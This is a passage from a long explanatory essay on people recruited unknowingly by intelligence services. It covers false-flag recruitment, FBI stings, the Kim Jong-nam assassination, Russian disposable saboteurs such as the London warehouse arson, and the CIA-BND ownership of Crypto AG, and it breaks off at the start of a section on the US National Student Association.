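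Ethel Gee, a clerk at a British naval research base at Portland in Dorset, also said at her trial in 1961 that she had thought she was helping an ally, the United States. She and her lover, Harry Houghton, had passed documents to a man she knew as Commander Alex Johnson of the US Navy. He was Konon Molody, a Soviet officer who lived in London as a Canadian businessman. The jury convicted Gee, and she got 15 years. A defendant in her position would say she had been deceived whether or not it was true, and the deception wouldn't have made the handover legal. But it could have mattered a great deal to her before the trial, because giving secrets to a friendly navy is much easier to justify to yourself.

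A false flag can also harm the country being impersonated. In January 2012 the journalist Mark Perry reported in *Foreign Policy* that Israeli intelligence officers had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni militant group responsible for bombings in Iran. American officials described to him internal memos from the last years of George W. Bush's presidency and said the Israelis had used American passports and dollars. An unnamed Israeli official called the report "absolute nonsense" and argued that if it were true, Washington would have made the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, unwelcome there.

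The public evidence can't settle whether Perry is right. If he is, a captured Jundallah member could have sincerely told Iranian interrogators that he worked for the CIA. A low-level agent usually knows too little to give investigators an answer, but a false-flag recruit gives them a wrong answer that he believes is true.

### Posing as the recruit's own government

The KGB analysts of 1988 got their best results by recruiting people in the name of their own country's security service. People who worked for the Americans in North Africa might agree to help that service because they saw doing so as "an inevitable necessity". So the KGB recruited a local counter-intelligence officer, who knew he was working for Moscow, and he recruited a technician at the American consulate in the name of the local service.

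This flag hardly limited the KGB, since any host country might want to spy on an American consulate. The technician helped with an operation that apparently involved hiding equipment there. The Americans later found the hiding places but couldn't connect them to the Soviet Union, and the technician didn't betray his recruiter. The Daily Beast's *The KGB Playbook for Infiltrating the Middle East* explains that he kept silent because he feared prison, torture or death at the hands of the local service, which knew nothing about the operation.

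Recruiters now also use false flags by telephone. In December 2024, Russia had a wave of fires and small explosions at banks, cash machines and government offices. The Russian authorities blamed swindlers calling from Ukraine, who they said had posed as police, security officers or bank officials. Some of the attackers were pensioners who had already lost their savings to the callers and thought they were helping to catch criminals or would get their money back. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, has warned that Russians pose as SBU officers to draw Ukrainians into attacks inside Ukraine.

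Each government has an interest in blaming the other, and it can be hard to tell an intelligence officer from an ordinary fraudster who has started using his victims for arson. Either way, these callers don't need the years of preparation that the KGB needed. An official-sounding caller may be able to get a frightened person to set a single fire, whereas Safo had to keep Baumgarten convinced for months.

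### Stings against suspected spies

Counter-intelligence services also use false flags, mostly to catch people who are already willing to spy. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow from 1987 to 1992. The Los Angeles Times reported in *FBI Agent Arrested in Sting as Spy for Moscow* that a former Soviet official later told the FBI about him. The FBI moved Pitts to its training academy at Quantico, where he would see fewer secrets, and in August 1995 its officers contacted him, posing as Russian intelligence. They wanted to incriminate him and find out how much he had already given away.

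The sting lasted 16 months and cost almost $1 million, according to ClearanceJobs. Pitts took $65,000 from his supposed Russian handlers. According to the FBI's *United States v. Earl Edwin Pitts*, he gave them classified information and a stolen handset from a secure communications device in return. He also gave them a key, a lock combination and his identification badge so that they could smuggle a technical expert into the academy.

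His wife nearly ruined the operation within days, according to *FBI Agent Charged With Spying For Russians*, an Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review. She had spoken to a man with a Russian accent at the door and found a letter in her husband's study that mentioned the Russian service. She took her worries to another FBI agent, the best man at their wedding, who knew about the sting.

It is unclear whether the false flag ever fooled Pitts. He found a surveillance device in his office in November 1995 but carried on. The Moscow Times article *Affidavit FBI Agent Motivated by Greed* cites court papers in which he apparently never realised that the Russians were the FBI. But NOIR4USA's *Inside The Mind Of A Spy* reports that Pitts later told a psychiatrist he had known he was doomed as soon as the "Russians" reappeared. The psychiatrist concluded that he was in effect trying to get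 caught. Both versions are convenient for the people who told them, because the first makes the FBI's deception look perfect and the second saves a trained counter-intelligence officer from having fallen for it.

In 2009 an FBI employee posing as a Mossad officer approached Stewart Nozette, an American space scientist who had held high security clearances. The FBI chose this cover because Nozette had once been a paid consultant to an Israeli state-owned aerospace company. He answered questions about secret satellites in exchange for cash, pleaded guilty to attempted espionage and was sentenced to 13 years in prison. The US Justice Department did not accuse Israel of any wrongdoing.

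The limit that frustrated the KGB in Austria doesn't much affect a sting, because the FBI didn't need the secrets themselves. It could use as evidence anything that a real Russian or Israeli officer might plausibly request. The recruit's mistake about his employer also has a different legal effect in a sting. Gee's belief that she was dealing with an American was no defence, while Nozette's belief that he was dealing with a foreign service was a large part of his crime.

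### How recruits reacted to the truth

In the early 1970s, KGB officers posed as a secret circle of former German army officers who wanted to found a right-wing organisation in West Germany. Yuri Drozdov, a KGB general who played a baron just back from South America, gave this account in a 1995 German magazine article, translated in Espionage History Archive's *Operation Scorpion* (2015). One of his men recruited Heidrun Hofer, a BND secretary and the daughter of a German army captain. She supplied NATO plans and missile positions until her arrest in December 1976. During questioning she jumped from a sixth-floor window, and prosecutors never brought the case to trial. The BND assumed that she had been working for East Germany.

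Drozdov claimed that Hofer was only there to protect a better source, a BND officer he had recruited at Innsbruck in 1972. The officer's father had held a senior rank in Hitler's army, and Drozdov sent the father his regards at the end of the meeting. By the time the KGB shut down the fake circle, the officer had long since worked out whom he was serving. The KGB told him that nothing would happen to him if he kept quiet. Drozdov said in 1995 that nobody had ever exposed the officer. He may have been telling the truth, but a former CIA specialist suspected that Drozdov might just be taunting the BND.

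If Drozdov's story is true, his officer was in much the same position as Baumgarten. Each had already committed a serious crime when he learned who was behind it, so he couldn't report the deception without incriminating himself, whether or not he felt any loyalty to Moscow. Stories like Drozdov's probably make false-flag recruits look more dependable than they are, because a KGB general is unlikely to recount an operation that ended when the recruit went straight to the police.

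Someone who has done nothing wrong has much less to fear from coming forward. Before Söhler, the Stasi had sent another Romeo to Bonn, who spent years with Erna Knaupmeier, a telephonist in the chancellor's office. He never told her that he was a spy and seems to have got little useful intelligence out of her. She had told her superiors about the relationship when it began, and when he disappeared to East Berlin in 1962, she reported that too, and they didn't punish her.

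## People who did not know what their task was for

Baumgarten knew he was giving away secrets and was wrong only about who received them, but people can also be wrong about what their task is for. On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport and smeared the nerve agent VX on his face. He died on the way to hospital.

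Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought Kim was a stranger they were pranking for a video. Men who claimed to be producing a prank show had hired them separately some weeks earlier. The men had them put harmless liquids on strangers in places such as shopping centres and hotels, and paid Aisyah around $100 each time. The men said they were Japanese, Chinese or South Korean, but the Malaysian police identified them as North Koreans.

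Prosecutors charged both women with murder, alongside four North Koreans who had flown out of Malaysia on the day of the attack. The prosecutors argued that the pranks had been training and the show a cover story. Security footage showed both women hurrying to washrooms after the attack, which the prosecutors said was because they knew they had poison on their hands, though people would wash off any oily liquid. Two days later, Huong went back to the same airport, where police arrested her. Her lawyers said she was expecting to film another prank, and it's hard to think why an assassin would have returned.

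In August 2018 the judge ruled that the women had a case to answer, and said he could infer a "well-planned conspiracy" between them and the four men. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving the court a reason. They refused to drop Huong's, but three weeks later they let her plead guilty to causing hurt by dangerous means, and she was home by May. No court decided what either woman had known. North Korea denies any involvement, and nobody has tried the four men.

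The women's story is probably true, at least in outline. Few people would knowingly put a nerve agent on their bare hands for what they were paid to do a prank, and the organisers had nothing to gain by telling them. The rehearsals also make more sense if the women didn't know. They let the organisers check that the women would turn up and follow instructions, and they made the killing feel like something the women had already done several times without anyone getting hurt.

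### Small jobs first

Russia's recruiters also tend to start with harmless jobs, though later ones usually look much less innocent. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers. Moscow came to rely more on what officials call disposable agents, untrained people whom recruiters hire, usually online, for one or a few paid tasks. Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, told Sahuquillo that recruiters look for known criminals or people in personal difficulties and offer them well-paid work.

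Pay and risk then rise together, according to *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), the latest update of a dataset kept by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and Globsec. A recruit might start with a simple errand for a very small sum and end up committing arson or planting explosives. Recruiters have reportedly turned the early tasks into a game for teenagers, with challenges to collect information or deliver something.

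Maksym Leha, a 22-year-old Ukrainian who had just moved to Warsaw, was looking for extra work in February 2022 when he clicked on a Telegram advert offering money for drawing hashtags. NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram* describes how he became part of a group of 17 that planned to blow up a railway line carrying military equipment to Ukraine. His girlfriend later told Polish prosecutors that he often brought home cameras and SIM cards, which she thought were for sale, and that he said his trips out of town were for volunteering.

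Recruits are often only temporarily unaware of a task's purpose. Someone whose work began with hashtags must have noticed that it has changed by the time he is planning to blow up a railway. But like Baumgarten, he may learn the truth only after he has incriminated himself.

Russian services try to put at least two intermediaries between a handler and a recruit, according to UNITED24 Media's *Former Wagner Recruiters Now Target Europeans for Sabotage, Financial Times Reports*. In one case from the first ICCT and Globsec report, *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, court records show that a task passed through at least five people before it reached a heavily indebted 21-year-old who knew nothing of the wider context.

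For *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, a reporter from OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, posed as a recruit and contacted one link in such a chain. The reporter chatted with "Privet Bot", the account that later featured in the London trial. Officials from four European security agencies said the conversation closely resembled real cases of Russian recruitment. A German security source told OCCRP that low-level agents often can't tell whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service.

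Handlers give some recruits a false reason for the task rather than no reason. When a disposable agent failed to burn down a house, his Russian handlers offered a bounty for the arson in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely said that people of colour lived there. A lie like this attracts people who wouldn't do the job for money alone. It may also make them less careful about finding the right house, because the people they think they are attacking don't live there.

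A saboteur can also understand the damage he is doing without knowing its purpose. Ukrainian courts have convicted more than a dozen foreigners of sabotage, according to OCCRP's *In Ukraine, Contract Saboteurs Fuel Propaganda About a Pro-Moscow Resistance*. Ukrainian authorities say that Russia wanted, among other things, to create the illusion of a resistance movement inside the country. If so, making the sabotage look like the work of local rebels mattered more than the damage itself, and a foreigner who thought he was only being paid to damage a railway was helping to fake that movement.

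### What each man knew about the London fire

The Leyton case records are detailed enough to distinguish what Earl knew from what the fire-setters knew. Earl joined a Telegram channel called "AP WAGNER CHAT" in June 2023, nine months before the fire. A much larger pro-Wagner channel, Grey Zone, ran at least eight adverts in 2023 and 2024 inviting people in Europe to contact Privet Bot and join the fight against Ukraine's supporters.

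By March 2024 Earl was telling people online that he worked for a private military company and would pay for intelligence. Four days before the fire, Privet Bot asked him whether he could get into bank accounts holding money for Ukraine. The Central Criminal Court found that he also knew the warehouse held aid for Ukraine. The day after the fire, he told a contact about another warehouse to burn in the Czech Republic "for 35 thousand". So he knew who wanted the fire and why, and that it was one of several jobs.

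The others knew none of this before the fire. Mensah, whom Reeves knew from college, was off work with a leg injury. The other two fire-setters were Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, who was effectively homeless at the time.

| Man | Knew who ordered the fire | Knew of the link to Ukraine | Money, by his own account | Arrested | Custody for the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Yes | Yes | Received €5,000 | 10 April 2024 | 9 years |
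| Reeves | No | No | Promised £8,000 | 18 April 2024 | 9 years |
| Mensah | No | No | Promised £20,000 | 19 April 2024 | 9 years |
| Rose | No | No | Unclear | 1 August 2024 | 8 years |
| Asmena | No | No | Unclear | 1 August 2024 | 7 years |

Earl, who knew the full purpose of the fire, and Mensah, who knew almost nothing about it, each got nine years in custody for the arson. Earl also got six more years for planning attacks on a Russian dissident's businesses in Mayfair, and two for drugs. The sentences for the fire were the same partly because Earl pleaded guilty to the full charge, while Mensah admitted only simple arson and went to trial on the rest. They were also the same because the purpose of a fire matters little to a charge of arson. The more serious charge depended on whether the men had been reckless about human life. They could judge that risk for themselves, because there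 were flats in a building five metres from the warehouse and a driver in a lorry parked very close to it.

In Kuala Lumpur, by contrast, the charge was murder, and prosecutors had to prove that the women intended serious harm. People who don't know the purpose of their task have real legal protection if the task looks legal, but very little if they have agreed to burn down a building.

Earl was to be paid £9,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit Disposable Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), yet Mensah said that Reeves had offered him more than twice that. Either someone was exaggerating or none of the intermediaries expected to pay in full. There is no evidence that Mensah ever received the money.

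One reported reason for the cut in Earl's fee is that he hadn't waited for final confirmation. Privet Bot told him it had to approve the time and place of the next fire. The men at the warehouse couldn't have warned him, because they didn't know anyone above him had to agree. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire. The judge thought the Mayfair attack would very likely have gone ahead if they hadn't.

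### How many there are, and how many knew

ICCT and Globsec count only incidents they can confidently attribute to Russia, often after an investigation has ended. Their total rose from 110 in the first report to 151 in February 2026, but only 12 of the 41 added incidents took place in the second half of 2025 or later. The other 29 were older, including 20 from 2024. The count for recent months is therefore always too low, and an apparent fall in sabotage may just reflect a delay in identifying it.

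Suspected cases can far outnumber proven ones. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while the dataset has 15 German incidents for all four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the authorities rarely find out who was responsible.

Of the 172 people in the dataset, 44 had a criminal record and 11 were under 18. About half had travelled to the country specifically for the job, most of them for a few hundred euros. Roughly 90% worked with at least one other person.

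It is harder to say how many knew whom they were working for. More than half of the 131 people in the first report knew, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*. According to the 2026 update, all but one of the 26 people identified as having clear pro-Kremlin views knew they were acting for Russian intelligence. But young recruits often did not know who the client was.

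The update gives the group led by Earl as an example of its pro-Kremlin "believers", but only Earl knew about Russia before the fire, and the judge thought that even his enthusiasm might have been role play. The researchers may have counted only Earl, but if they counted the whole group, their figure for the share who knew is too high.

If more than half really did know who they were working for, hiding the employer can't be essential to the method. Someone who knows the employer may still have no idea why it wants a particular building burned.

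The first report classed 89 of its 110 incidents as carried out and 21, about one in five, as foiled. The true share of foiled plots is probably higher, because security services often don't disclose the plots they stop. An attack can also go ahead and achieve little. In September 2024, a network working for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine's army. The second pair of men, who had come from Spain, failed to set the equipment alight.

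Some arrests began by chance. VSquare reported that in Latvia, a note found by accident led the authorities to a sabotage network with agents in several countries. In Lithuania, an arrest began with an odd request to a stranger. Reader Supported News' *Inside Russia's Secret Campaign of Sabotage in Europe* describes how a contact called "Warrior" unexpectedly asked a woman named Anna for a favour involving a bag. In the police sting that followed, Anna left the bag in a station locker, and officers followed the young man who collected it and arrested him on a bus to Riga. He was Daniil Bardadim, a 17-year-old from southern Ukraine, and he admitted to an arson attack.

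Like Erna Knaupmeier in Bonn, Anna had no crime of her own to hide.

### People who carried bombs

Several people in Russia and Ukraine have carried a bomb without knowing what it was, or without knowing when it would go off. In April 2023 Darya Trepova gave the Russian military blogger Vladlen Tatarsky a statuette that exploded and killed him at a café in St Petersburg. She said she had thought it contained a listening device, and that she had asked her contact beforehand whether it was a bomb. If she did ask, she had at least suspected the truth, and then believed the person with the most reason to lie. She was still in the room when it went off, which supports her story, but the court sentenced her to 27 years in prison.

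The people who moved the bomb that damaged the Crimea bridge in October 2022 had less reason to be suspicious, since many of them were doing ordinary freight work. The explosion killed the lorry driver and four other people. Vasyl Malyuk, then head of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, later said that his service had used many people without their knowledge, and that Russia had arrested people who were going about their normal business. A Russian court still gave eight men life sentences in November 2025. Principals rarely say publicly that their agents were innocent, and Malyuk's statement didn't help the men. The court had little reason to believe the SBU, which would presumably say the same about agents who had known.

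In March 2025, two boys aged 15 and 17 were carrying a bomb in the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk when it exploded, killing the older boy and badly injuring the younger. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, said that Russian handlers had recruited them online and set the bomb off remotely. The boys apparently knew they were carrying a bomb but did not know that their handlers were willing to kill them with it.

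ICCT (2025) compares such cases to the "proxy bombs" of the early 1990s, when the IRA made people deliver explosives, and notes that Russian recruiters sometimes use blackmail. The comparison is limited because the IRA's drivers generally knew what they were carrying and obeyed because of threats to themselves or their families, while recruiters don't need to threaten a teenager who expects to be paid.

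More than a fifth of Russia's recruits in Ukraine are children, the SBU says in CEPA's *Terrorism's Future*. The SBU set up a Telegram chatbot for reporting recruiters, which soon received more than 1,300 reports. The agency says Russia is now making more attempts with less success. Russia's killing of its own couriers presumably deters potential recruits who hear about it.

Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026) counts at least 240 minors detained inside Russia over sabotage and terrorist attacks since the start of the full-scale war. Law enforcement attributed 205 of these cases to money and only six to scammers. Two students, aged 15 and 16 at the time, found an arson job on a Telegram channel and thought it would be easy money. They were sentenced to nine and six years. Some of the official motives may be wrong, but they suggest that most of these teenagers knew they were committing a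 crime.

### Cheap and deniable, or unreliable and quickly caught

The German source who spoke to OCCRP called low-level agents "cheap, fast and safe". They are cheap, and mostly safe for the people giving the orders. Many of the agents are Ukrainian, and RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* discusses the danger of treating the attacks as the acts of individual Ukrainians. An arrest can then help Moscow if it turns the public against refugees.

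However, these agents often do the work badly. They burn things clumsily or fail to burn them at all, so someone has to check. The GRU's network in Lithuania included a Cuban whose job was to assess the damage, which meant paying for another plane ticket and risking another arrest.

The claim that these people are quickly caught is the weaker of the two criticisms. Schuurman (2026), in *Russia's low-level agents*, studied 145 of them and found that more than a third took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in more than one country.

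In *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (The Moscow Times, 2026), Kevin Riehle, who studies Russian intelligence, argues that people should stop using the word "disposable" because it draws attention away from agents who escape notice and move on to more complex tasks. One of the three Ukrainians who blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland in November 2025 seems to be such an agent. He had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence for some time and had already taken part in a failed bombing of a factory in Ukraine. The Polish attack narrowly failed to derail a train, and all three men escaped to Belarus.

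Both readings are partly right, but the first explains more of what Russia does. A principal that pays a few hundred euros for an attack can tolerate many failures, especially when the police can't reach it. The agents face nearly all the consequences of getting caught. This works as long as no single job matters very much, and it probably doesn't matter much which warehouse burns. Russia seems to use different people for other work. *Constrained yet Dangerous* (Hosaka 2026), a report for an Estonian think tank, treats the GRU's "disposable assets" separately from direct action by its specialised units.

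The men who organised Kim Jong-nam's death could not rely on repeated attempts, because he would have been on his guard after the first failure. The two women they used apparently did not know what they were really doing, but the organisers met them in person, rehearsed with them for weeks, and reduced the task to one simple movement. This took far more work than posting an advert on Telegram, and it left two witnesses with strong reason to tell the police about the men who had hired them.

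## Companies owned by an intelligence service whose staff did not know it

The men who hired Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong had to keep up the pretence of a prank show for only a few weeks. An intelligence service that wants people to work for it unknowingly for years can use a front company, a business it secretly owns or controls. Some front companies are shells with a registered address and hardly any staff. Others make real products, and most of their employees have no reason to think they work for anyone but ordinary shareholders.

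The best-documented example is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed that the CIA and Germany's BND secretly owned it. The fullest version of that article, the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, relies heavily on a CIA history from 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008. Both histories describe the operation as a triumph. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, had no doubt that the CIA history was genuine but found mistakes in what it said about Switzerland (*Fall Crypto AG*, 2020).

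### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, Crypto's founder, made his fortune selling a cipher machine to the US Army during the Second World War. In 1951 he had dinner in Washington with his friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker. In the CIA's version, they agreed that Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved of, and weaker ones to everyone else. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* gives a messier account, in which American officials twice turned the deal down and Hagelin behaved as though they had accepted it. The CIA signed an agreement with him in 1960 and paid him for the sales he lost.

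In the mid-1960s, customers began to want electronic cipher machines, which Hagelin's engineers barely knew how to build. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, offered to design the part that encrypted the messages. These machines produced a long stream of apparently random ones and zeros and combined it with the message. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever mathematician could design a stream that looked random but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Most other eavesdroppers would still be unable to read the messages.

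By the end of the 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80 and ready to sell. French intelligence, in partnership with the Germans, made him an offer in 1967. Two years later the Germans asked the Americans to join, and the CIA agreed on condition that the French stayed out. The BND took over the company on 4 June 1970 and gave the CIA half the shares eight days later. Hagelin received 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million, but at the 1970 exchange rate it was closer to the $5.75 million that the Daily Herald reports.

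### Who knew what

The BND and the CIA hid their ownership of Crypto behind a chain of intermediaries. Crypto belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein, whose shares belonged to whoever physically held them, so no register listed an owner. A local law firm, Marxer and Goop, handled the paperwork and dealt with a German trust company as the buyer. The trust company thought it was acting for a West German federal property office, which was a cover for the BND. The BND passed half the shares to the CIA in a private agreement that neither the lawyers nor the trust company saw.

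Ownership was compartmentalized as in a cell network, so anyone who questioned one intermediary would learn only about the next. The lawyers did know they were hiding something. According to the BND's history, their annual fee was mostly for "their silence and acceptance".

The two services also had a second cover story. If anyone questioned Crypto's ownership, the German engineering company Siemens would pretend to be the owner. This was believable because Siemens advised Crypto in return for 5% of its sales and helped with its products.

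Different people therefore had different wrong ideas about the company:

| Who | Knew that the CIA or BND owned Crypto? | What they believed or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives Sture Nyberg and Heinz Wagner | Yes | The truth |
| German trust company | No | A federal property office was the owner |
| Head of Motorola, which developed parts for Crypto | No, but knew he was helping US intelligence | Siemens was the owner |
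| Most engineers | No, though many became suspicious | The designs came from Siemens |
| Salesmen such as Hans Bühler | No | The machines were secure |

Nyberg was the only member of the new board who knew about the CIA. The owners kept Hagelin's management style, including good pay and a small sailing boat staff could use on Lake Zug. Sales more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, to 51 million francs, and the workforce grew to over 250.

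### What the two services read

Miller says Crypto sold machines to more than 120 countries, while Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring put the number at over sixty in *Operation Rubicon*. The figures may differ because not every customer was a target. Crypto Museum lists 62 countries that the leaked documents identify as targets, though the true number is probably higher. Friendly governments were supposed to get secure machines, but the Americans kept taking allies, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, off the list of those that would. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had ties to the West and never bought from it.

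At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. The NSA could read 80 to 90% of Iran's messages. After Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in 1979, President Jimmy Carter regularly called the NSA's director to ask how the Iranian leadership was reacting, and the director could answer about 85% of the time. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's messages.

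The effect of ownership is probably best measured by comparison with a competitor. The NSA could read 96% of the messages it intercepted from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, but only about 7% of those from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss firm they did not control. The targets also paid for the operation through their purchases, which kept Crypto profitable for years. The BND handed over the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park.

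### Engineers who repaired the weaknesses

The German cipher agency sent its designs to Crypto through the Siemens advisers. The NSA sent its designs through Motorola or a cover firm called Intercom Associates, whose "consultants" visited the factory. Crypto's engineers had to build machines around algorithms they hadn't written, and they repeatedly found flaws that their managers stopped them from fixing.

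Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed some of them anyway. In 1974 he repaired a machine after Austria and Yugoslavia had noticed a weakness in it, and he later did the same for the Syrian army. The NSA found that it could no longer read Syria's messages and complained to Wagner, who fired Frutiger in March 1977. The CIA was furious with Wagner because it would have preferred to keep Frutiger on the payroll and quiet.

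Its worry was justified, because that same year Crypto's former head of development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered it to put weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked army signals specialists to check, but they didn't get a suitable machine until 1982, from a neighbouring country. The specialists found that its circuits didn't match the user documentation, but they could neither prove tampering nor rule it out.

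Accounts differ on how much Frutiger knew while he worked there. In the CIA's version, he had worked out the secret himself. But in February 2020 he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known all along, had cooperated with the Americans, and had left for reasons of conscience. Minutes from 1975 do place him at a meeting with NSA and CIA staff posing as Intercom consultants. He also repaired Syria's machines without permission, which a fully cooperative man would hardly have done, so he may have cooperated for a time and then changed his mind.

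In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer. The NSA warned him that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, tested one of the company's newer machines and concluded that they could break its cipher by comparing just 100 characters of a scrambled message with the original. Caflisch also designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. The factory had made 50 machines with the algorithm before the managers noticed. The managers sold those machines to banks to keep them away from governments.

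She and Spörndli were doing the jobs Crypto had hired them to do, not trying to sabotage an intelligence operation. In late 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two Crypto employees how to break one of the company's machines. NSA staff flew to Germany with a repair that would have left the machine readable to the NSA, but learned that Crypto's engineers had already given the customer a repair of their own.

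Each time engineers who did not know about the operation discovered a weak algorithm, the NSA had to supply a better one, which usually took more computing power to break. The engineers therefore made the operation more expensive even when they did not expose it.

Wagner told a few of them part of the truth, that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits, which seemed to calm them. A partial explanation like this can work better than a denial because it accounts for what people have already noticed.

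But the two services decided that they needed an expert inside the company who knew the secret. They first tried a Siemens engineer, who couldn't handle the secrecy, began drinking heavily and lost the job. In 1979 they found Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor. He travelled to Munich for what he thought was a job interview with Crypto and Siemens. At the lunch break, two men kept him behind and told him who really owned Crypto. He agreed to help before leaving the room.

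Widman met the American and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought their designs back to the engineers. His academic standing made it hard for anyone at Crypto to argue with him. The weaknesses also became subtler. They had to pass the usual statistical tests and look like human error if anyone found them. After the Falklands War, Widman persuaded the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that their main Crypto machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

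### A salesman with nothing to confess

Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, after he flew to Tehran in March 1992. The charges included spying and bribery but did not mention rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted to exchange him for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over the murder of a former prime minister. The Daily Herald instead describes the arrest as Iran finally acting on old suspicions about Crypto.

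Bühler spent nine months in custody and could not reveal who owned the company. He later said that if he had known about the machines, the Iranians would have got it out of him. According to Crypto Museum, Iran had arrested three other people with him, including the owner of Crypto's Iranian distributor and an Iranian military officer. Bühler's ignorance protected the CIA and the BND but not the people he did business with. He had also travelled to Iran for years without knowing how dangerous his job was.

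The company obtained his release for $1 million, which the BND secretly provided after the CIA refused to contribute. Crypto fired him in March 1993, again against the owners' wishes. He had come home suspecting that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did, so he contacted former colleagues, including Frutiger. In March 1994 he accused the company on Swiss television.

Bühler was safe to send to Tehran because he didn't know the secret. He was hard to silence afterwards for the same reason, since he hadn't deliberately deceived anyone and so had nothing to hide and good reason to be angry.

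### Why the secret lasted until 2020

The federal police interviewed Bühler again and spoke to 20 other people from the company, including board members. Only two could describe any tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The search for the owners ended at a Liechtenstein foundation with German money behind it. Michael Grupe, who had succeeded Wagner and knew the truth, denied the accusations on television, and the CIA's historians thought his denial may have saved the operation. Crypto paid Bühler 250,000 francs to settle the dispute, but he talked to the press again.

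The suspicion was never really secret after that. The Baltimore Sun described the 1975 meeting in a 1995 article and named one of the NSA officials who had been there. Der Spiegel (1996) pointed to President Reagan's claim of "irrefutable" evidence that Libya had bombed a Berlin disco in 1986. American intelligence had evidently been reading messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin.

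Nobody outside could prove who owned the company. An engineer who found a weak algorithm couldn't be sure it was deliberate, and even one who was sure didn't know who had ordered it. Few people knew, and most of them believed in the operation.

Customers also made the deception easy for the owners to sustain. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately. Many governments never got round to replacing their machines. Andreas Linde, a Swedish businessman who bought Crypto's international business in 2018, said he had dismissed the stories as rumours. He assumed that so many governments must have tested the machines and would have stopped buying them if they were unsafe. If those governments were relying on one another in the same way, the long list of customers was weak evidence that the machines were secure.

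The BND left the operation in 1993, partly because the Bühler affair had frightened it, and the CIA bought its share for about $17 million. The CIA carried on alone until it sold off the company's assets in 2018. The chain of lawyers and trust companies had hidden the owners from investigators for decades. Proof came from the owners' own records. German intelligence had received a copy of the CIA history around 2005, which later reached journalists along with German papers. The history named the people involved and explained what they had done.

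### What Swiss intelligence knew

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information from autumn 1993, long before the journalists found out, that American and German intelligence owned Crypto and that the company exported weak machines. It didn't try to stop this, but collected technical details so that it could break the weak machines itself. It later obtained such details with American consent.

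Within the service, only its head and one or two others knew at any time, and they did not tell their military superiors or the defence minister. When the federal police tried to find out who owned Crypto in 1994, the intelligence service told them it had no indication that foreign services were behind the company. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that the intelligence service had no authority to put its own interests ahead of a police investigation, and that politicians should have made the decision.

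Accounts conflict over whether one of those politicians, Georg Stucky, knew who owned Crypto. Stucky, a member of parliament, sat on the company's board from 1992. The CIA history and other files indicate that management told him about the real owners in spring 1994 and believed he had told the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger. In 2020 Stucky denied having known. Villiger thought he and Stucky had probably discussed Crypto, but did not remember hearing who owned it.

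Later officials could have learned more but chose not to. In 2017 staff explained to Markus Seiler, then head of Swiss intelligence, why his service could read the weak machines and what he might do about it, but he refused to accept a written note. No defence minister learned of the operation until 2019. The parliamentary delegation concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for Crypto's activities because its intelligence service had worked with the Americans by mutual agreement.

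The Swiss authorities always received secure machines from Crypto. However, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) states that another Swiss firm, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services. Crypto Museum says that the CIA owned Omnisec as well. If so, Swiss intelligence was using insecure devices from a CIA company while it kept the CIA's ownership of Crypto secret.

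### Students who swore an oath

The CIA also secretly funded the US National Student Association, which represented American students at home and abroad. From the early 1950s, the agency paid for much of the association's international work through charitable foundations, to compete with Soviet-backed student groups. The CIA could not appoint the association's leaders, as it could at Crypto, because the students elected new officers every year.

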